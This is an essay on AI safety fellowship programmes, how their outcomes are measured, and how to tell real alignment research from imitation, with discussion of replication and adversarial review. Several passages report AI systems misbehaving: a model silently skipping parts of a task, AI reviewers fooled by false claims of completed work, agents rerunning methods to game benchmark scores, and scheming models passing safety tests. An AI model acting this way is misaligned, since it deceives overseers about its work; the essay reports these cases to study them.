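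Not all responses were hostile. One reviewer, who had paid the post little attention when it appeared, reread it and gave it +4, finding its account of flinching insightful and agreeing that recruitment was a problem. The reviewer did not give it +9 because Wentworth seems to assume that good researchers must confront the whole problem directly, whereas people with well-developed taste can do great work by following their curiosity. Many fellows have had little time to develop such taste, so this defence may apply better to senior researchers.

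### What the programmes measure

Good data on what happens to fellows and their projects would help settle some of this. In 2026 an evaluation specialist audited the published results of 17 programmes, including MATS, SPAR, ARENA, BlueDot and AI Safety Camp. The specialist was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes.

| What a programme might publish | Programmes that did so, out of 17 |
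|---|---|
| A comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Measures of success chosen before the cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the headline figure | 2 |

Most of the published figures are about careers. LASR Labs says in its recruitment posts that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. BlueDot says 25 per cent of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but doesn't define the term. Even if these figures are accurate, it is hard to judge the programmes' effect without knowing how many of the same people would have found such jobs anyway. In MATS's alumni survey, to which 46 per cent responded, 30 per cent of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have entered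 the field by another route.

MATS also asked about publications, and 78 per cent of those who responded thought that theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines a weaker answer with a stronger one. Kidd adds that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field faster, and he quotes the founder of Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS. If that is right, it is a substantial achievement that a count of papers would miss. But publications and jobs are both easy to observe. A programme that judges itself by them has the same incentive as Bob's funders, and it would score just as well if every paper only imitated research.

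AI Safety Camp, one of the less well-funded programmes, is the only one of the 17 that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors warned that its participants were already interested in the subject and might not have needed the camp. Kidd thinks the camp had more reason than other programmes to commission the assessment because it was struggling to raise money. He says Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. Better evidence may therefore exist in private.

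The auditor proposed comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected, since the two groups should be about equally able. One programme would be too small for this. If 60 per cent of 30 accepted applicants worked in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 40 per cent of 30 rejected ones, the standard error of that 20-point difference would be nearly 13 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 300 people in each group, the standard error would be 4 points.

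Someone who runs courses for another programme, ML4Good, also objected that its organisers run each course mostly for the best three of about fifteen participants, whom a comparison of borderline applicants would leave out. The auditor, replying to someone else's question about exceptional participants, argued that the very best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

Early promise is hard to judge. The audit cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers on early impressions and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two people with the highest later ratings had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* gives its author's history as an example. OpenAI rejected him for internships in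 2017 and 2018 without an interview, and reviewers harshly criticized the mediocre first draft of his first paper. He still became a safety researcher, though a critic who had read only that draft might have concluded that he was role-playing.

Nobody appears to have compared newcomers' projects with senior researchers' on any measure of substance, such as whether the metric was valid or whether the result could have changed anyone's mind. The claim that beginners are especially prone to imitation therefore rests on impressions like those of the reader who had met 100 to 200 people. Kidd has suggested that a panel of experts could assess what fellows produce by the end of a programme, and such a panel could grade senior researchers' papers in the same way, with the names removed. It would have to allow for the fact that mentors often supply the question, so a fellow's weak project may be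 a senior researcher's idea. The experts would also disagree, since many safety researchers consider some of their colleagues' work useless or worse. If Wentworth and Gietelink Oldenziel both sat on the panel, a low grade might reflect only the views of whichever one gave it.

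## How to tell an imitation from research

A panel grading papers with the names removed would have to judge by the papers alone, and AI systems can now do most of the work of producing one. They write the code, run the experiment, plot the results and draft the text. A tidy report with a baseline and a limitations section is no longer even evidence that somebody spent weeks learning how such reports work.

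### Posts that look like research

New users send LessWrong many such reports. *Raemon's Shortform* describes how the moderators' queue changed over eight months. At first, many newcomers believed a chatbot had become aware while talking to them. Later, more reported months of experiments with ChatGPT in which they had removed parts of a network or altered its internal activity. These posts look plausible at a glance but usually do not explain why the experiment should interest anyone. The writers often say they are not experts and have tried in good faith to check the work. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of the posts were legitimate.

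In a later exchange, the moderator thought these people had probably built and run the code they described, but were "missing layers and layers of judgment". They would alter a model's internals and then test it by asking it simple questions, but the answers were meaningless. The moderator thought anyone helping them would have to start by telling them that their first round of work was "basically fake". Their problem is the ignorance of Feynman's islanders rather than role-play, since they seem to want an answer but do not know what would count as one.

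Someone in that exchange described two beginners whose programs had failed. One wanted to draw lines on pictures so that an image classifier would misread them. He stored the lines' widths and angles in the format that machine-learning programs use and ran a standard optimiser. But his drawing step broke the mathematical link between a line's angle and the classifier's error, so the optimiser could not improve the lines. The other beginner repeatedly failed to reproduce a paper on genetic algorithms from its published instructions, then learned from a working version that modern programs add two standard techniques. The first beginner had built something that looked like a machine-learning program, while the second understood how the method should work but lacked a practical detail that a short summary of recent work could have supplied.

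People inside the training programmes also use AI heavily. A MATS participant described an experiment that Claude mostly carried out in about a day. The participant supplied the idea and about two hours of criticism. Claude turned the idea into a testable design, wrote the code, ran 400 trials, had eight copies of itself judge the results and wrote the analysis. A fault in the data affected 68 per cent of the runs, and only one of the eight judges reported it. The participant checked the report and confirmed the fault, but someone who only wanted a finished experiment could easily have ignored it.

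Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests that even experienced users have trouble noticing such gaps. Its author gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small project that involved reproducing a published result, and the model often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. When asked whether it had completed the instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. The author thinks AI systems are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it. The author expected models to improve within a year, and newer ones may have, but thought the problem would very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree about what a good answer is. Much of alignment research consists of such tasks, and a beginner is poorly placed to notice when a model has done them badly.

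### What automated researchers can already do

Measuring a known failing and training it away is a natural first project, but AI agents can now do it without a beginner's help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is Anthropic's study of ten such failings and was itself a project in the company's fellowship.

Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failing for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, choose a training method and write a short paper about it, with an abstract, a motivation and at least five references. Only after writing the paper would it train a small open model for about half an hour, submit the model to a separate program for scoring and post the result for the other agents. The agents wrote 1,601 of these papers across all the runs.

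The benchmark design made it hard to do well by accident. Each failing had three to five benchmarks from different sources, and the agents never saw the test questions. For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these results as its score. A method that closed 40 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 27 per cent. The researchers also kept back one benchmark that the agents' instructions never mentioned. For all ten failings, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden benchmark. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

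Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failings. Each person had up to eight hours, and together they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failings. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that began from one of the human ideas did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

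The comparison favored the agents, as the researchers acknowledge. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods were each scored with a random error of about 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high. The check that training had not damaged the model's general ability was also loose, because it could catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failings, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and these drops passed.

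The difference in cost is harder to explain away. At the study's rate of $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for 48 hours cost up to $960, excluding the computing used to train the models. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. A fellow who spends ten weeks on one training fix for a well-known failing is competing with a process that tries about 150 fixes in two days. Chen and colleagues still want people to choose or build the benchmarks, the step at which questions of validity arise.

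Chen and colleagues confirmed 39 attempts by agents to cheat. In 26 of them, the agent ran the same method again in the hope of a luckier score. People also repeat experiments until they work, but they seldom record why as clearly as one agent did when it reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

Even honest success on every known failing may be weak evidence that a model is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that alignment research depends on judgements that people make badly and cannot easily check, such as how much a test on today's models reveals about a more capable one. If developers train agents to win human approval for such judgements, the errors that remain will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss.

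A set of correct papers can also support a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is not scheming but share an assumption nobody has noticed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers initially think the model is equally likely to be safe or scheming. Each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time, and the model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test, the chance that it is scheming is about 17 per cent.

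Nobody in this example intends to deceive. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, because copies of one model have the same blind spots and can produce far more papers. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues argue this without experimental results, but Chen and colleagues hardly dispute it, since they limit their own claims to failings that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. A newcomer can tell readers which assumption her paper depends on, though she can't control how they combine it with other papers.

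### One project, written up twice

Feynman's examples supply five tests of a piece of research, and critics of newcomers' work suggest two more: which hard part of alignment the project bears on, and what result would have made its author drop the idea. An invented project shows how two papers with the same outline can do very differently on these tests.

Suppose a fellow wants to make a chat model more honest. She writes 300 questions about medicine, law and chemistry, each with a nudge towards a false answer, such as a manager who hopes to hear that a drug is safe. She then fine-tunes the model on 500 examples of an assistant resisting similar nudges about everyday facts, and tests it again. Her paper has a threat model, a benchmark, a baseline, a training result and a section on limitations. According to the abstract, dishonest answers fell from 52 per cent to 27. A second fellow has the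 same idea and follows the same outline.

| Test | First paper | Second paper |
|---|---|---|
| Reports what could invalidate the result | Warns that the sample is small | Says in the abstract that many false answers turned into evasions |
| Rules out rival explanations | Counts every false answer as a lie | Also asks each question without the nudge, and trains a comparison model on ordinary examples |
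| Fits something it was not built from | Uses only its author's 300 questions | Adds 100 questions that a colleague wrote afterwards |
| Repeats the baseline | Uses a figure from week two, before its author reworded the questions | Measures the original model again with the final wording |
| Publishes whichever way it comes out | Reports the best of four training runs | Reports the run planned in advance, with the others in an appendix |
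| Bears on a hard part | Mentions superintelligent deception in the first paragraph only | Asks whether honesty about facts anyone can check carries over to facts only a specialist can check |
| Could have made its author drop the idea | Names no such result | Required true answers to rise at least 10 points above the comparison model |

When the baseline is measured again with the final wording, the original model gives false answers to 132 of the 300 questions, or 44 per cent. Eight points of the first fellow's improvement therefore came from rewording the questions. The model also gets 60 of those 132 wrong when nobody nudges it, so those 60 are mistakes rather than lies. It knows the answers to the other 240 questions. For simplicity, we assume the trained models know the same 240.

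| Model | True answers | Evasions | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 | 8 | 72 |
| Trained on ordinary examples | 172 | 10 | 58 |
| Trained on honesty examples | 177 | 34 | 29 |

Training on honesty examples produced half as many lies as training on ordinary ones, but only five more true answers, a gain of 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 4. Evasions, such as advice to ask a pharmacist, replaced most of the lies that disappeared, and the first fellow's scoring counted them as successes. The second fellow had required a gain of 10 points, so she drops the claim that her training makes the model more truthful. She instead reports the shift from lying to evasion, which also appeared on her colleague's questions.

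Both fellows trained on everyday facts because such examples were easy to write. The second noticed that this made her experiment relevant to the vault problem, because the vault's owners could also label only the answers they could check. She has studied a mild version of that problem, with a small model and questions whose answers somebody already knows. Soares would probably say that she has learned nothing about how to aim a powerful mind at a goal. But she can say which part of the problem her experiment preserves, whereas the first fellow's paragraph on superintelligence would fit almost any paper.

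A reader who skimmed both abstracts might prefer the first because its fix seems to work. An AI system could also add all the second paper's virtues to the first one's text, including a rule for when to drop the idea, even if the author never made one. Such a rule is useful as evidence only if the author wrote it down before she saw the result. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by freezing each agent's short paper before training began. A fellow can do much the same by emailing her rule to her mentor in the first week.

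### Breaking a plan before running it

The second fellow could have found the problem with evasions sooner by playing builder/breaker, an exercise MATS has included in its curriculum. Suppose the builder proposes to train a model on honest answers and then trust what it reports about its own plans. The breaker objects that the model might learn to evade questions. The builder adds a penalty for evasion, and the breaker replies that the model could instead become a human simulator and say whatever its grader believes.

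After an hour, the builder knows that the plan needs a way to reward truths the grader doesn't know. Both players have to discuss the whole plan, or the missing step may always seem to be in a part they aren't discussing.

A round takes an afternoon and no computing, so a beginner could work through the five proposals that Benson-Tilsen recommends in about a week. Finding a partner who knows the usual ways plans fail is harder. An AI reviewer could stand in, but the Redwood Research author found AI reviewers surprisingly gullible. Another model's write-up sometimes convinced them that the model had done work it hadn't, occasionally even when the author had told them to look for that kind of cheating. On relatively straightforward work, the author got a reasonable picture by asking for criticism and telling the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions. A fellow should therefore give the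 reviewer her code and data as well as her summary.

Counterexamples worked well in the Alignment Research Center's contest, but nobody appears to have measured whether newcomers who practise finding them later choose better projects. A beginner who learns to find a possible failure in every plan might also never run an experiment.

### Repeating a result before extending it

The Cornell student whom Feynman advised wanted to repeat an old experiment before changing it. Alignment researchers rarely do this formally. In *zroe1's Shortform*, zroe1 reported trouble reproducing several well-received safety papers. The writer called one paper, with more than 100 points on LessWrong, "mostly false" and attributed its impressive statistics to a very specific way of running the test, but declined to name it, so nobody else can check that verdict. The writer also estimated that a junior person could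 find out how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year.

Roe, who posts under that name, later set up Second Look Research, which ran its first fellowship in the summer of 2026. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* explains its approach. The replicators rebuild an experiment from its written description, because rerunning the original code would repeat any mistakes in it. They then check whether the claims survive a statistical test, whether the effect appears in more than one family of models, whether the comparison was fair, and whether the code reveals a limitation that the paper omits. Roe expected most papers to hold up with at most two minor problems. He also warned that a team told to find bad papers would find them whether or not the papers were bad.

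One commenter doubted that the work was worth paying for, and asked for a recent paper whose flaws had misled people for longer than necessary. Roe cited an older Redwood Research paper on adversarial training, but this is rather weak support because its authors later admitted themselves that parts of their write-up were misleading. Roe argued more convincingly that successful replications are useful too, because researchers who know which results are solid can better decide what to build on.

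Second Look's researchers think many of the most interesting results from their first fellowship came from trying old experiments on new models. They report that Google's experiments on monitoring a model's written reasoning still give similar results with GPT-5.5, which is much more capable than the models Google tested. They say less about what the fellows learned, and a list of completed replications can't show whether those fellows will design better experiments of their own.

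Ten to 25 hours is 2 to 5 per cent of the about 480 working hours in three months. Some checks are quicker. One researcher quoted in *Where are the AI safety replications* reproduced parts of the subliminal learning paper in three hours on the day it appeared, then ran a workshop at MATS where fellows attempted it. A thorough replication takes much longer. Second Look's fellows found code that was missing or did not match the paper, and they sometimes spent longer writing up a replication than programming it. Even a minimal version of a larger experiment can cost thousands of dollars in computing.

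The effect on a newcomer's career may matter more. Second Look's researchers accept that rerunning old experiments is unlikely to lead to a full publication, and a newcomer needs something to show for her work. She can reduce this risk by repeating only the result she intends to extend. If the second fellow had started by reproducing an existing honesty benchmark, it would have taken her about a week, and she would have had a method she understood and a baseline she could trust before writing any new questions.

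### Asking someone else to refute it

Researchers are poor judges of their own work, so some reformers want other people to have the regular job of trying to refute it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes eight principles, one of which is that an independent, hostile team should try to reproduce any major safety claim. It would have journals publish critics' reports alongside the original paper, choose some claims by lottery for outside checking, and reward people who find flaws. It also suggests that funders set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety research budgets for these attempts at reproduction.

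The demands depend on what a paper claims. Someone exploring an idea would only have to label conjectures, list uncertainties and declare any conflict of interest. An experiment meant to guide other researchers would also need a plan written in advance, a full account of negative results and enough material for others to repeat it. An author who claims to have reduced the risk of deception would need an independent replication or a serious outside attempt to break the result. The first fellow makes that kind of claim, but the second does not, so she could meet the lighter requirements herself, probably in a few extra days.

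The case for change rests partly on a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is tiny and only one person scored it. The author also scored eight influential papers against the principles and states that independent verification scored near zero in every research area, but the accompanying table gives averages of 0.75 to 1 out of 2 in three of the four areas and zero only in the other. The paper describes the code as a proposal and "not a validated intervention", and does not test whether it would improve beginners' work.

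Interpretability research offers an example of what outside checking can add. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that disagreed about how a network produced the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, and that they couldn't be compared directly because they had used different methods. The reviewers of the first two papers had apparently seen nothing wrong with either, and a hostile replication of just one might not have resolved the disagreement.

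Lan and colleagues list common mistakes with a check for each, such as running an interpretability method on a random network or disabling a component to see whether the behaviour changes. A beginner could use the list in an afternoon, but they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. "Epistemic Norms" raises the same concern about box-ticking and relies on random inspections to discourage it. A paper's statement that its author ran a control is weak evidence until someone examines the control.

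A beginner usually can't commission a team to attack her result, but she can ask another fellow to spend two days trying to disprove it, and do the same in return. The main risk is that friends will be too gentle, so it may help to agree that the critic gets a named section in the paper if the result fails.

Comparing two groups of fellows may give better evidence on these practices. The summer that Second Look's fellows replicated papers, XLab, a centre at the University of Chicago, also ran a separate fellowship for original research. Someone could follow both groups for two years and have experts grade the fellows' next projects without knowing which fellowship each person attended. The fellows chose where to apply, so a difference in grades might reflect the kind of person each programme attracted. A fairer test would use a lottery to decide which willing applicants spend their first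 two weeks on a replication.
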